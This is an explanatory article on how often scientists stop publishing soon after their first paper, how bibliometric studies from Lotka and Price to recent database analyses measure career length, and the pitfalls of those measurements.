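# Short-career authors in science: how common they are, what their turnover does to knowledge, and what it suggests for AI alignment research

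## What publication records can show about a scientist's career

A short-career author is someone who stops publishing scientific papers within a few years of their first. Examples include doctoral students who publish from a thesis and then take a job in industry, hospital doctors who help with a single trial, and researchers who wanted to stay in science but found no post. Scholars have tried to count such people since the 1970s, partly to learn what kind of working life science offers and partly because laboratories lose experience when people leave.

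The subject raises three questions. Have short careers become more common, or is part of the apparent rise due to longer author lists and changes in measurement? How does turnover, the steady replacement of departing researchers by new ones, affect the growth of knowledge? What do the answers suggest for AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend? Many people enter that field through fellowships, which are funded, fixed-term research placements that usually include mentoring and typically last a few months.

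Much of the evidence on career length comes from lists of published papers, which show only part of a scientist's work.

### From papers to careers

Large bibliographic databases, such as Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science, catalogue papers. Each entry gives the title, journal, year, authors' names and usually their institutions. A computer program then decides which papers under the same or similar names belong to one person, a step called author disambiguation. Researchers treat the first paper in a person's record as entry into science, the last as exit, and the time between them as the length of the career.

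Someone with papers in 2001, 2002 and 2006 thus has a career of five years, including the years without a paper. Studies differ slightly in how they measure career length. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) places exit in the year after the last paper, so a person who published only in 2000 has a career of one year. *Mapping the Gender Attrition Gap in Academic Psychology* (Zhao, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) places exit in the year of the last paper, which makes the same career zero years long. *Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996–2025* (Fujiwara, 2026) counts only the calendar years in which a person published. An astronomer with one paper in 1999 and another in 2015 has two active years by that count, but a career of sixteen years when measured from first paper to last.

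A transient author is one whose publications all fall within a short period. A continuant keeps publishing over many years, with or without gaps. Some researchers set the cut-off for "short" at a single year and others at several, so a percentage of transients means little unless the cut-off is known.

### One hundred new authors

A cohort is all authors whose first recorded paper appeared in the same year or period. In a hypothetical cohort of 100, 40 stop publishing after the first year, ten more stop by year five, and the other 50 continue, some for decades.

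The survival curve shows the share of the cohort still publishing after each number of years. Here it starts at 100%, drops to 60% after one year and reaches 50% after five. The cohort half-life is the time by which half of the cohort has exited, which here is five years. Most people in this cohort either leave almost at once or stay much longer than five years, so the half-life is not a typical career length. If the 50 who remain publish for 25 years on average, the mean career in the cohort is about 13 years.

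The hazard is the probability that an author still active at a given career age exits in the next year. In the first year, 40 of the 100 authors leave, so the hazard is 40%. Over the next four years, ten of the remaining 60 leave, a hazard of between 4% and 5% a year. Boekhout, van der Weijden and Waltman (2021), in *Gender differences in scientific careers*, divide each year's leavers by the people still active. Dividing by the original 100 would make leaving late in a career look less likely than it is, because few of the 100 are still active by then.

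Two cohorts can have the same half-life but very different patterns of departure. Suppose that exactly ten people from a cohort of 100 leave every year. The half-life is again five years, but the hazard rises from 10% in the first year to almost 17% in the fifth, because the same number of people leave a shrinking group. In the original example, the risk of leaving was highest for newcomers, whereas here it grows with time.

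A half-life can also change sharply when only a few careers do. If the ten people who left between years one and five had left in the first year instead, the half-life would fall from five years to one, even though the careers of the other ninety people in the cohort would be the same. Readers therefore need the survival curves to judge a reported collapse in half-lives.

### The workforce in a single year

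A cohort contains people who started together. Employers and funders more often want to know about everyone at work in a given year, whenever they started. The turnover rate is the share of that active workforce that exits in a year, and the replacement rate is the number of people entering divided by the number leaving. Boothby, Milojević and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, combine the two in a formula for growth:

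G = T × (R − 1)

G is the yearly growth of the workforce, T is the turnover rate and R is the replacement rate. In a workforce of 1,000 with a turnover rate of 10%, 100 people leave each year. At a replacement rate of 1.2, 120 arrive, and the workforce grows by 20 people, or 2%. A field that loses 5% of its workforce a year and takes in 1.4 people for each one who leaves also grows by 2%, with half the turnover rate. We can therefore infer little about how long people stay from growth alone.

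One-year authors can be a large share of each cohort but a small share of the workforce. Suppose 100 authors like those in the example arrive every year, and the long-stayers last 25 years on average. Once the numbers settle, about 1,320 people are active in any one year, and turnover is a little under 8%. One-year authors make up 40% of every cohort but only 40 of those 1,320 people, or 3%. A reader may find the 40% in one paper and the 3% in another, and both can be correct because the first is a share of new authors and the second is a share of everyone active that year.

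The turnover rate also depends on who counts as active. Fujiwara counts people only in years when they published a paper. Counting them in every year between their first and last papers gives a larger workforce, so the same number of departures produces a lower turnover rate. People who return after a long gap also make arrivals harder to count. Fujiwara therefore reports both first-time entrants and a wider group of "renewal authors", which includes everyone active in a year, new or returning, who had no paper in the field during a set number of preceding years.

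### Split and merged records

These calculations assume that one record means one person. Disambiguation programs make two basic errors, and the errors push career lengths in opposite directions.

Splitting divides one person's papers between two or more records. A chemist who publishes from 1995 to 2015 and changes her surname in 2003 may appear as two chemists, with careers of about eight and twelve years. A misspelt name on a single paper is a worse problem here, because it creates a separate author who seems to have published only once. Splitting therefore creates false short careers and inflates the number of authors.

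Merging puts the papers of different people into one record. If one J. Li publishes from 1998 to 2000 and another from 2010 to 2012, a merged record shows one fourteen-year career instead of two short ones. Merging is more likely when surnames are common or catalogues give only initials. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), on Chinese names, cites a profile under the name Wang credited with 11 papers per day, the combined work of hundreds of people. *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018) notes that programs that match authors by surname and initials find fewer authors than more elaborate programs do, possibly because they merge different people.

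Implausible careers can reveal errors in author records. *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* (2024) measures how long about 5.8 million biomedical researchers in OpenAlex, an open database, took to get from their first paper to their first as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. The timings contained a pattern that real careers would almost never follow. It persisted across several years, which pointed to a systematic problem with the records.

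The size of these errors may change over time, which would distort trends in career length. Boekhout and colleagues point out that Web of Science largely lacks first names for papers from before 2006. When a program has only initials, it is more likely to treat different people as one author, which makes careers look longer. Better records of names could therefore explain part of an apparent shortening since then. A growing number of authors with very common surnames would have the opposite effect. The size of the errors also varies between databases and countries.

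Researchers usually deal with splitting by dropping authors with very few papers. Boothby and colleagues, who regard splitting as the most common error in their data, remove everyone with a single paper. Kwiek and Szymula also require at least two papers, and Boekhout and colleagues require three, because records with one or two are relatively likely to be mistakes. These filters also remove real transient authors, who often have just one paper. In the example, suppose that each of the 40 people who left in the first year wrote only one paper. Removing them leaves 60 people, of whom 50, or 83%, are still publishing after five years. The half-life becomes much longer than five years, even though the careers themselves are the same. Boothby and colleagues accept that their filter may make them underestimate how many people leave.

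### The edges of the data

An author who seems to have stopped publishing may publish again after the period a database covers, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. Boekhout and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose last paper in their data dates from 2017 but who publishes another in 2020, after the data end. In a naive count, that person would be counted as leaving in 2017. The problem is worst for people who started recently, because someone who entered two years before the end of the data cannot show a career of more than two years. Recent cohorts therefore look short-lived even when nothing has changed, and the distortion grows towards the present. Boekhout and colleagues see a sharp rise in departures in the final years of their data and treat it as an artefact.

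Researchers guard against this with a gap rule, which sets how long someone must go without publishing before they count as having left. *Reproducing scientists' mobility* (2018) treats two consecutive years without a paper as departure from academia, while Zhao and colleagues wait five years. A researcher who publishes every fourth year would count as having left under the two-year rule but as active under the five-year rule, so a short rule produces false exits. A long rule limits the use of recent data. Zhao and colleagues, whose records run to July 2024, can classify people as having left only if their last paper appeared in 2018 or earlier. Boothby and colleagues instead estimate for each field how often publishing resumes after a gap of a given length, and adjust their counts accordingly.

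Some people stopped publishing too recently for anyone to judge whether they have left. Survival analysis, a set of methods for measuring the time until an event, can still use their records for the period in which their status is clear. The standard version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works year by year. Suppose 100 authors enter in various years and 60 are still active one year later. Twenty of the 60 started so recently that the data end at that point. Of the 40 who can be followed for another year, four leave, a hazard of 10%. The estimated share surviving two years is 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%. The 20 with unfinished histories count towards the first year's rate but not the second's. This works if they would have left at the same rate as the 40. If newer authors leave faster, a single curve for all authors will hide the difference, so it is better to draw a separate curve for each cohort,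 as Kwiek and Szymula do.

The start date of a database can also make careers look shorter than they were. A professor who has published since 1980 looks like a newcomer in data that start in 1996, and if she retires in 1997 she looks like a transient. Researchers can avoid this by excluding the early years from their analysis. Boothby and colleagues have data from 1980 but begin their analysis in 1990, and Zhao and colleagues, who consider Scopus reliable from 1996, include no cohort earlier than 2000.

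### Four things that an exit can mean

Even in perfect records, an exit would be only the point after which no further papers appear. The scientist may have left a field, academia, or research altogether, or just stopped publishing. Some invented cases show how these differ.

| Person | What has happened | In the main journals of the old field | In a database of all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| An astronomer moves to climate science and publishes there | Left the field | Exit | No exit |
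| A computer scientist joins a company and keeps publishing in the same journals | Left academia | No exit | No exit |
| A chemist does research for a drug company that keeps its results secret | Left academia, ceased to publish | Exit | Exit |
| A biologist takes a university post with teaching only | Left research, ceased to publish | Exit | Exit |
| A physicist becomes a tax inspector | Left the field, academia and research, and ceased to publish | Exit | Exit |

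The chemist, the biologist and the tax inspector look the same in publication records. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge this limit and call what they study "publishing careers". They quote Preston's 2004 book *Leaving Science*, which calls exit from science "a slippery concept". Fujiwara also cautions that publication data cannot establish anyone's employment status.

Surveys can distinguish people who do research outside academia from those who no longer do research. *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* sorts people with doctorates by their current work: academic research, academic teaching, research outside academia, and science-related jobs without research. However, surveys reach far fewer people than a database does. Publication records also miss people who train as researchers but leave before a first indexed paper, as Zhao and colleagues note, so some of the shortest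 research careers go uncounted.

These meanings are easily confused. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) measured cohort half-lives in three disciplines, and its abstract defines them as the time over which half of a cohort "has left the field". In Georgia Tech's news release, the same people have "left academic publishing", and in Taylor's news article on the study, *Scientists Don’t Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*, they have moved on "to other professions". According to Kwiek and Szymula, the data came from the principal journals of the three disciplines. An astronomer who switched to climate science and published for another thirty years would therefore be counted as having left. "Left the field" is the closest of these descriptions, but the data show only who stopped publishing in the field's main journals.

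## The 1970s: Price and Gürsey count the authors who appear for a single year

The American mathematician Alfred Lotka counted papers per author half a century before anyone counted short careers. He tallied the entries in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 for every chemist whose surname began with A or B. He reported in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Lotka, 1926) that 3,991 of the 6,891 chemists, or 58%, had one entry, 1,059 had two and 493 had three, while the biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346. Lotka found much the same pattern in a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions, where 59% of the 1,325 contributors appeared once.

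Lotka's law states that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. If 600 people wrote one paper, about 150 wrote two and 67 wrote three. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the law predicts that 1/1.64, or 61%, of authors have a single paper. Later work has criticized how Lotka fitted his curve. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, point out that he left out chemists with more than 30 papers. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, found that a curve with fewer extremely prolific authors fits the full chemistry data better. Neither objection affects the 58%, because Lotka counted it directly from the data.

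Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, built on Lotka's work in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price's law holds that an elite equal in number to the square root of all authors writes at least half of the papers. In a field of 10,000 authors, that elite would be 100 people.

A person can end up with few papers by leaving early or by writing slowly, and neither law distinguishes between the two. Lotka's chemists with one entry may also have published before 1907 or after 1916. Studying careers required following named people from year to year.

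### A slice of the alphabet

In *Studies in Scientometrics I: Transience and Continuance in Scientific Authorship* (1975), Price and Gürsey used the annual author lists of the Science Citation Index, the forerunner of Web of Science, to count authors who appeared for a single year. The index covered more than 2,000 journals from all sciences and listed every name on a paper, not only the first. The study first appeared in the Brazilian journal *Ciência da Informação*, then elsewhere in 1976.

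Price and his Yale colleague Suha Gürsey wanted to check the names by hand, so they could not use the whole index. They took the authors from Pah to Palecek in each annual list from 1964 to 1970. They had looked for a part of the alphabet without a famous scientific family or a surname so common that several people might be counted as one, but their sample did include Pal and Pak, common names in India and Korea.

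The slice held 506 names. Of these, 281 (56%) appeared in only one annual index, 86 in two, 49 in three, 32 in four, 30 in five, nine in six and 19 in all seven. The counts fall as the number of years rises, except that more authors appeared in all seven years than in six.

The edges of the data inflate the 56%, since 25 of the 281 authors appeared only in 1964, the first year covered, and 59 only in 1970, the last. But the figure is lowered when two papers from one short project fall on either side of New Year, because a transient then counts as a two-year author. Among everyone listed in a given year, the share of one-time names was much smaller, about 25%.

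### Following authors into and out of 1967

Price and Gürsey built their model around 1967, the middle year, because they could look three years in each direction. Of every 100 authors publishing in 1967, 55 had also published in the previous three years, 41 of them most recently in 1966, 11 in 1965 and three in 1964. The other 45 looked like newcomers. Sixty-five of the 100 published again by 1970, and 35 did not. The transients were the 25 who seemed to be both newcomers and leavers. That left 20 recruits, who started in 1967 and carried on, and ten established authors who stopped.

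Three years is a short time in which to judge whether an author is new or has left. Using the 1964 and 1970 authors, whom they could follow for six years, Price and Gürsey estimated that about six in every 100 authors stop publishing for three years or more and then return. They therefore lowered the number of newcomers per 100 from 45 to 39. They could not tell how many of the six had been miscounted as transients, so the true number of transients could be anywhere from 19 to 25. They settled on 22, which left 17 recruits.

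The established authors now numbered 61, of whom 41 had published the year before and 20 had not. Price and Gürsey imagined a fixed pool of C continuants, each with the same probability p of publishing in any year. The number who publish in two consecutive years is then C × p × p, and the number who publish this year after missing the last is C × p × (1 − p):

Cp² = 41

Cp(1 − p) = 20

Adding the two equations gives Cp = 61. Dividing the first equation by this gives p = 41/61, or 0.67, so C is 61/0.67, or 91. A continuant therefore published in about two years out of three. Of the 91 continuants, 61 published in 1967 and 30 happened not to.

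Any two such counts will give values for p and C, but the lengths of the gaps in authors' publishing records provide a separate check. With these values, 14 authors in 100 should return after missing one year, five after missing two and two after missing three. For authors who published in 1964, followed forwards, the figures were 15, five and two. For those who published in 1970, traced backwards, they were seven, five and six, a much poorer match.

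In their final model, Price and Gürsey used a growth rate of 7% a year. The index was gaining authors at about 10% a year, partly because it kept adding journals, and they thought 7% was closer to the real growth of science. They also assumed that 4% of continuants stop each year, half through retirement and death and half through moves into teaching, administration and other posts, but admitted that they had no data for this. With those losses, the pool of continuants needs recruits equal to 11% of its size each year to grow by 7%.

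| Per 100 authors publishing in a year | Count for 1967 | Corrected for long gaps | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transients | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Recruits | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Established continuants | 55 | 61 | 67 |
| Established continuants in their last year | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Further continuants, silent that year | not estimated | 30 | 33 |
| Transients as a share of newcomers | 56% | 56% | 67% |

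The claim that two thirds of newcomers were transient thus rests partly on assumption. Price and Gürsey reduced the recruits from 17 to 11 but kept all 22 transients, although newly added journals would have brought in one-time authors as well as lasting ones. The assumed 4% loss also implies that continuants stay for 25 years on average. *The Relation between Source Author and Cited Author Populations* (1975), their follow-up on the same slice of names, estimates that stay at a little under seven to 20 years, depending on the assumptions, with a revised figure of about 14. At 14 years, roughly 7% of continuants would leave each year, the model would need 14 recruits, and 61% of newcomers would be transient. It seems safest to say that between half and two thirds of new authors in the 1960s appeared for a single year.

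Price and Gürsey argued that these people could not have just moved to another field, since the index covered all fields. This is an advantage over studies of one subject. Gordon, in *Transient and continuant authors in a research field*, found that most of the literature on terrorism came from people who wrote one or two articles in the field and then moved to another subject. But the index left out many journals. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) cites an estimate of 26,000 journals of interest to scientists and technologists in 1966, when the index used 1,573. A researcher who published every year in a local journal and once in an indexed one would count as a transient.

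### The authors who never missed a year

A single probability of publishing for all continuants doesn't fit the data over longer periods. In the final model, the number of continuants equals the number of authors publishing in a year, which was 96 for 1964. If each had a two-thirds chance of publishing in any given year, 96 × (2/3)⁷, or about six, should appear in all seven indexes, but Price and Gürsey found 19.

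Raising p to 0.79 for everyone would produce 19 but spoil the fit for shorter runs. The share of continuants who published for at least three years in a row was 33%, and for four years 25%. It then levelled off at 21%, 19% and 20% for five, six and seven years, whereas a constant chance of dropping out would have kept lowering it. Price and Gürsey concluded that about 20% of continuants form a core who publish every year. The 67 established authors in the final model therefore consist of 20 core members and 47 others.

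They left p at two thirds for the others, but if the core never misses a year, the remaining 80 continuants supply 47 authors, and their chance of publishing is 59%. The size of the core is also uncertain because it is estimated from 19 people. Sampling error alone would allow a range of about 13% to 29%.

### Time served and time to come

Price and Gürsey then claimed that the longer an author has been publishing, the longer that author can expect to continue. They derived this from a second form of Price's law, in which the number of authors with at least n authorships (an authorship is one person's name on one paper) is proportional to 1/(n(n + 15)). The share of authors who get from one authorship to two is then (1 × 16)/(2 × 17), or 47%. The share who double their total from 15 to 30 is 33%, and for very prolific authors the share who double their total approaches 25%.

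They considered this chance of doubling "rather constant" and argued that authors differ more in how long they publish than in how fast. If both points hold, an author's chance of doubling their output is roughly their chance of doubling the length of their career. Someone who has published for two years would be about as likely to reach four as someone who has published for ten would be to reach 20. The hazard would be very high at the start and fall steadily afterwards.

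This is a deduction from paper counts, because seven years of data cannot show what happens in year 20. It also depends on authors publishing at similar rates, and those in the same study did not. Single-year authors averaged 1.1 authorships a year, those who lasted four years averaged 2.0, and the core averaged 3.7, so some of the difference in total output must come from pace.

A falling hazard also would not show that staying in science makes a person less likely to leave. If some members of a cohort always have a high risk of leaving and others a low one, the high-risk members leave early, and the average risk among those who remain falls even though nobody's own risk has changed. Price preferred the explanation that success breeds success. His 1976 paper models each author as drawing from an urn that starts with one red ball and two black ones. A black ball ends the career, while a red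 one means another paper and adds a further red ball to the urn. Two thirds of authors stop at the first draw, and those who continue have an even chance of drawing red at the second and a three-in-five chance at the third.

The urn model reproduces the two-thirds figure, but that is weak evidence that its mechanism is right. Price applied the same mathematics to incomes, word frequencies and journal citations, and Lotka had warned in 1926 that the form of such a curve "throws little or no light" on what produces it.

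The study's output figures are also partly derived. Price and Gürsey concluded that the least productive 75% of authors account for 25% of papers, and that the core probably produces more than half. Their yearly rates imply a smaller share for the core. Twenty core members with four authorships each make 80, the 47 other continuants with two each make 94, and the transients and recruits add between 33 and 44. That gives the core a little under 40% of authorships and the transients about 10%.

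Other scientists seldom cited the transients. In the follow-up, 71% of single-year authors received no citations in the indexes for 1966 to 1968, whereas 19 of the 22 people who had published every year from 1964 to 1968 were cited in every index. But the citation index listed each cited paper only under its first author, and transients were often second or later authors, so a student who helped with a much-cited paper could appear uncited.

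### The argument from the seventeenth century

Price and Gürsey saw three barriers in a scientific career: the doctorate, a first post that includes research, and tenure. They thought that transience came first and that society fitted these institutions around it, rather than the institutions creating transients by turning people away. Productivity, they argued, was already about as unequal in the early volumes of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, long before doctorates or paid careers in science. They also said that the productivity curve is smooth, which suggested to them that people leave gradually and not at a few fixed barriers.

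Unequal output is evidently old, but the study does not establish whether short careers are too, because the number of papers people published does not show how long they worked. A seventeenth-century gentleman with one paper in the *Transactions* might have done experiments for 30 years and reported the rest in letters and books. The same inequality in papers implies equally short careers only if authors then also differed mainly in how long they published, and Price and Gürsey had tested that only on authors from the 1960s. Smolinsky notes that Lotka's law probably arises from a mixture of career lengths and publication rates, and different mixtures could yield similar curves. The curve's smoothness does not settle the question either, because people reach the doctorate or a first job after different numbers of papers, which would blur any steps in the curve.

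The evidence for the twentieth century is better, though still thin. Allowing for sampling error, between about 51% and 60% of the names in the slice appeared in only a single year, and the growth of the index makes the count of newcomers less certain. But if more than half of new authors in the 1960s never appeared in a second year, the half-life of a cohort was already no more than a year. That makes it harder to read the 2018 finding that half of a cohort now leaves within five years as a sign of decline. Anyone who reports much longer half-lives for the 1960s has to show what happened to the transients in those cohorts and whether the method counted them.

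## 2006 to 2016: Whole databases give conflicting answers

Price and Gürsey had to check their 506 names by hand. By the 2000s, researchers could download the records of millions of authors and compute when each one had started and stopped publishing. This nearly eliminated sampling error. But nobody can check three million names by hand, so the results depended much more on how a program matched names to people and on whom a database included. Some researchers concluded from such data that the share of scientists who stayed was shrinking, and others that little had changed in half a century.

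### The same number of long careers among more authors

*Publish or perish* (Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst, 2006) analysed more than three million author names from 1969 to 2004 in INSPEC, a database of physics, electrical engineering and computing. They called someone a long-life scientist if the person's first and last papers were at least 17 years apart, and compared the cohorts that began publishing in each year from 1975 to 1987.

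The cohorts kept growing, but the number of people in each who went on to a long career stayed almost constant, so their share fell. At face value, science was adding people who left sooner, not losing long-serving researchers.

Part of the fall occurs because the data end in 2004. Someone who started in 1975 could qualify with a paper in any of the 13 years from 1992 to 2004, but someone who started in 1987 could qualify only with a paper in 2004. If long-serving scientists publish in two years out of three, as Price and Gürsey estimated, about a third of the long-serving scientists in the 1987 cohort would not have qualified. Fronczak and colleagues told readers to ignore the dip in their counts for the 1980s, but the same problem also lowers the shares. The early part of the fall is more reliable, since the 1980 cohort still had eight years to qualify.

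They also told authors apart only by surname and initials, so some of their long-career scientists were probably several people whose records had been merged. It is hard to say which way this biased the trend.

Later cohorts of long-life scientists also published more than earlier ones. According to the fitted curves, those who started in 1985 were publishing about 1.1 papers a year ten years later, against 0.6 for those who started in 1975. Later cohorts had a tighter deadline, which favours frequent publishers and may explain some of the increase. If the rest is real, a constant number of senior scientists was writing more papers, which leaves room for more junior coauthors. That could help explain the extra short careers, although the study has no data on coauthors.

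### Leading journals and a model of short contracts

Fronczak and colleagues linked the trend to competitive pressure but did not show how competition would end careers. Alexander Petersen, a physicist then at Boston University, worked on that problem. In *Quantitative and empirical demonstration of the Matthew effect*, Petersen, Jung and colleagues (2008) studied 400,000 scientists who published in six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Cell* and *Physical Review Letters*, between 1958 and 2008. They measured the time from a person's first paper in a journal to their last, leaving out people whose papers in that journal all appeared in one year. Most of these journal careers were short and a few were very long. Careers in professional baseball, basketball and football followed a similar pattern.

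The Matthew effect is the tendency of success to bring further success. In the model, a scientist climbs a ladder, and the length of the career is the rung they have reached when it ends. The chance of moving up from rung x is:

g(x) = 1 − exp[−(x/x_c)^α]

Here x_c marks the change from newcomer to veteran, and α sets how quickly the chance of moving up rises at the start. With x_c at nine years and α at 0.4, values that fit some of the journals, a scientist on the first rung has a 34% chance of moving up at each step, and one on the ninth has a 63% chance. In this model, the risk that a career ends is the same for everyone at all times. Many people finish on a low rung because the early rungs take so long to climb, even though newcomers face no higher risk of being forced out. In Price's urn model, by contrast, each success lowers the risk of stopping.

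A physicist with papers in *Physical Review Letters* in 1990 and 1993 has a four-year career in that journal but may publish elsewhere for 40 years. Petersen and colleagues warn against treating a career in a journal as a whole scientific career. Their data describe how long people keep publishing in the top journals, which is much harder than staying in science.

A second model, from Petersen and Riccaboni's *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012), concerned short contracts. It simulated 1,000 equally able scientists competing for 1,000 papers in each of 100 periods. A scientist's chance of getting a paper was proportional to their past output, and the simulation varied how fast old papers lost their value.

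| Loss of a past paper's value | A quarter of scientists had stopped by | Half had stopped by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% of the maximum career | 100% |
| About 10% per period | 79% | 99% |
| About 63% per period | 2% | 5% |

When old papers lost their value quickly, a few periods without papers wiped out a scientist's record, and a scientist without a record got no more papers. Everyone began with the same ability, so those who dropped out were just unlucky. A few lucky scientists got most of the papers.

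Petersen and Riccaboni use the loss of value to represent short contracts, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A committee hiring someone for two years would normally read their whole list of publications, which is closer to the first row of the table than to the last. The study's real data covered 300 physicists, 200 of them highly cited and 100 of them assistant professors at American universities. All had already got through the early years in which most simulated careers ended. The model gives a plausible way for short contracts to end good careers, but Petersen and Riccaboni do not estimate how many they have ended.

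### Half leave after a year, and one in a hundred never misses one

In computer science, early departure was common but did not seem to be increasing. Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015), in *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem*, studied 1,327,115 authors in the Microsoft Academic Search database who had papers between 1960 and 2009. They measured a career from an author's first paper in the field to the last. About 53% of newcomers never published after their first year, a share that changed little over the five decades.

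About 95% of those who did publish again remained from each year to the next. At that rate, the average further career is 1/0.05, or 20 years. The rate was much the same at every career age, which contradicts Price and Gürsey's claim that the longer authors have lasted, the longer they can expect to continue. In computer science, their claim seems to have held only for the step from the first year to the second.

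The percentage held steady at 53%, but the kinds of people it counts may have changed. In 1960, when the field was new, 91% of newcomers published alone or with other newcomers. By 2009 only 22% did, and the rest had an established computer scientist as a coauthor. Wu and colleagues suggest that some one-year authors were engineers or visitors from other fields. Such people could have made up most of the early departures, and students most of the later ones.

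The result also varied with the database. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis for the same field and years on DBLP, a computer science bibliography with 838,185 authors. In their fitted curve, 42% of newcomers leave after one year, compared with 51% in the main data, and about 97% of the others remain each year, compared with 96%. The cohort half-life is therefore about six years in DBLP but one year in the main data, although the curves have the same general shape and Wu and colleagues regarded the results as similar. Split author records may explain some of the gap, since the team used the author labels in Microsoft Academic Search without checking them further.

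At the other extreme, some people publish every year, as Price and Gürsey's core did. In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) searched all of Scopus for authors with at least one paper in every calendar year from 1996 to 2011. Of 15,153,100 author records, 150,608 (1%) met this condition, while 58% had papers in only one year. Of all papers in the period, 41.7% had at least one author from this core, as did 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations. These shares don't measure how much of the work the core did, because a paper with 20 authors counts in full even if only one of them belongs to the core.

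Missing a single year was enough to exclude an author. Another 73,145 authors published in 15 of the 16 years, and 465,181, or 3%, published at least one paper in every two-year period.

The 15 million also include everyone who started after 1996 or retired before 2011, none of whom could have published in all 16 years. Ioannidis and colleagues also give figures that avoid this problem. Of the authors who published in 1997 after a year without a paper, 1.9% then published every year until 2011. That is about twice the headline figure but still very low.

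The same figures show that uninterrupted publishing became more common. Of the authors who started or resumed in 1997, 28.5% published again the next year and 6.9% lasted five years without a gap. For those who started or resumed in 2003, the figures were 31.8% and 9.4%. Better journal coverage in Scopus and a faster pace of publishing may each have contributed. In computer science, Wu and colleagues found that about 20% of authors with ongoing careers published in any given year until 1980, compared with 51% in 2005.

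Ioannidis and colleagues nonetheless worried that universities were using doctoral students as "a cheap workforce" and might be exploiting millions of young scientists without being able to offer them lasting careers. But the team could not tell which of the 15 million were doctoral students, and acknowledged that many might be trainees or support staff. A test of this concern would have to start with people known to have trained as researchers.

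### Following people with doctorates

Waaijer, Macaluso and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients*, did this with ProQuest, a database that holds most American dissertations. They searched Web of Science for papers by people who received doctorates in five fields between 1951 and 2010.

To avoid mixing up people with the same name, they kept only names that occurred once in ProQuest, had two or three initials and included an uncommon surname. They dropped names attached to papers in unrelated fields. The first paper had to appear between five years before the doctorate and three years after it (five in economics and psychology), and at least one paper had to be in the field of the degree. This left 26% to 30% of doctorate recipients, depending on the field.

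A career ran from the doctorate to the person's last paper within the next 30 years, but ended earlier if they went more than five years without publishing. The middle two columns below cover only people with at least one paper.

| Field | Published for over 20 years after the doctorate | Chance of a career of five years or less | Typical first paper, 1950s to 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | About 40%, fairly stable | Rose slightly | Moved to before the doctorate |
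| Chemistry | About 20%, fairly stable | Rose slightly | From the year of the doctorate or the year after to one or two years before |
| Genetics | About 40%, fairly stable | Rose slightly | Same as chemistry |
| Psychology | 15–20%, fairly stable | Rose slightly | Same as chemistry |
| Economics | 5–20%, rising | Fell | Two years after, no change |

The slight rise in short careers comes from a regression, and it is misleading for genetics. Short careers in genetics were more common in the 1950s and early 1960s than later, but so few people received doctorates then that those years hardly affected the fitted line.

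The finding about long careers covers only people who had their doctorates by 1985, because the publication records ended in 2015 and Waaijer and colleagues could not follow later graduates for the full 30 years. They could still measure early departures among people who graduated between 1986 and 2005, the group in which the small increase appeared. Their evidence that careers remained stable is therefore strongest for scientists who trained before worries about a shortage of permanent posts became acute.

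The search found no papers by many of the people with doctorates. Over the whole period, the share with at least one paper ranged from 25% in economics to 69% in astrophysics, and it fell in economics, astrophysics and psychology. So a stable 40% of the astrophysicists who published is a falling percentage of all astrophysicists with doctorates. Waaijer and colleagues suggest that doctoral programmes may have become less selective as they grew.

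They suggest several reasons why first papers came earlier. Research groups may have shifted work from staff to students, universities may have begun to treat publishing as part of a student's training, and larger teams may have given students authorship more often. The change does not affect their own measure of career length, because they count from the doctorate. Studies that count from the first paper also include students who publish before the degree and never again.

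Restricting the sample to rare names leaves out many people of Chinese and Korean origin, whose surnames are often common, and the results hold for them only if their careers were similar. In economics, the sample also shrank from 30% of doctorate recipients in the 1960s to 19% in 2006–2010. Surname changes still caused errors, and Waaijer and colleagues could not tell whether these had become more or less frequent. Some names in the sample probably still belonged to more than one author, and if this became more common as Web of Science grew, it could hide some real shortening of careers.

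### Why the answers differ

Waaijer and colleagues gave two reasons for the conflict with the 1% figure. They counted people as active if they published at least once in five years, whereas the Scopus study required a paper every year. They thought the choice of whom to study mattered even more. Scopus includes technicians and undergraduates, few of whom could expect a research career, while a doctorate qualifies a person for the academic posts in which long careers are possible. They also pointed out that the study of leading journals did not measure the length of whole careers.

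Hypothetical authors show how much the rules matter. The first three are American astrophysicists with rare names who received their doctorates and published their first papers in 1982.

| Author | Long-life scientist for Fronczak and colleagues | In the core of Ioannidis and colleagues | Career for Waaijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes every year until 2012 | Yes | Yes | Over 20 years |
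| Publishes every third year until 2009 | Yes | No | Over 20 years |
| Publishes every seventh year until 2010 | Yes | No | Two years or less |
| Receives a doctorate in 2000 and publishes every year from then on | Started too late | No | Too recent to measure in full |
| Works as a technician and appears on one paper in 1999 | Started too late | No | Not in the study |

The choice of whom to count can also produce a trend. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new authors go on to earn a doctorate, and eight of them publish for more than 20 years. The other 80 are technicians and undergraduates who all leave early. Long careers then make up 8% of the cohort. If teams later name twice as many technicians and undergraduates on their papers, the cohort grows to 180 and the share drops to a little over 4%, even though the careers of the people with doctorates have not changed.

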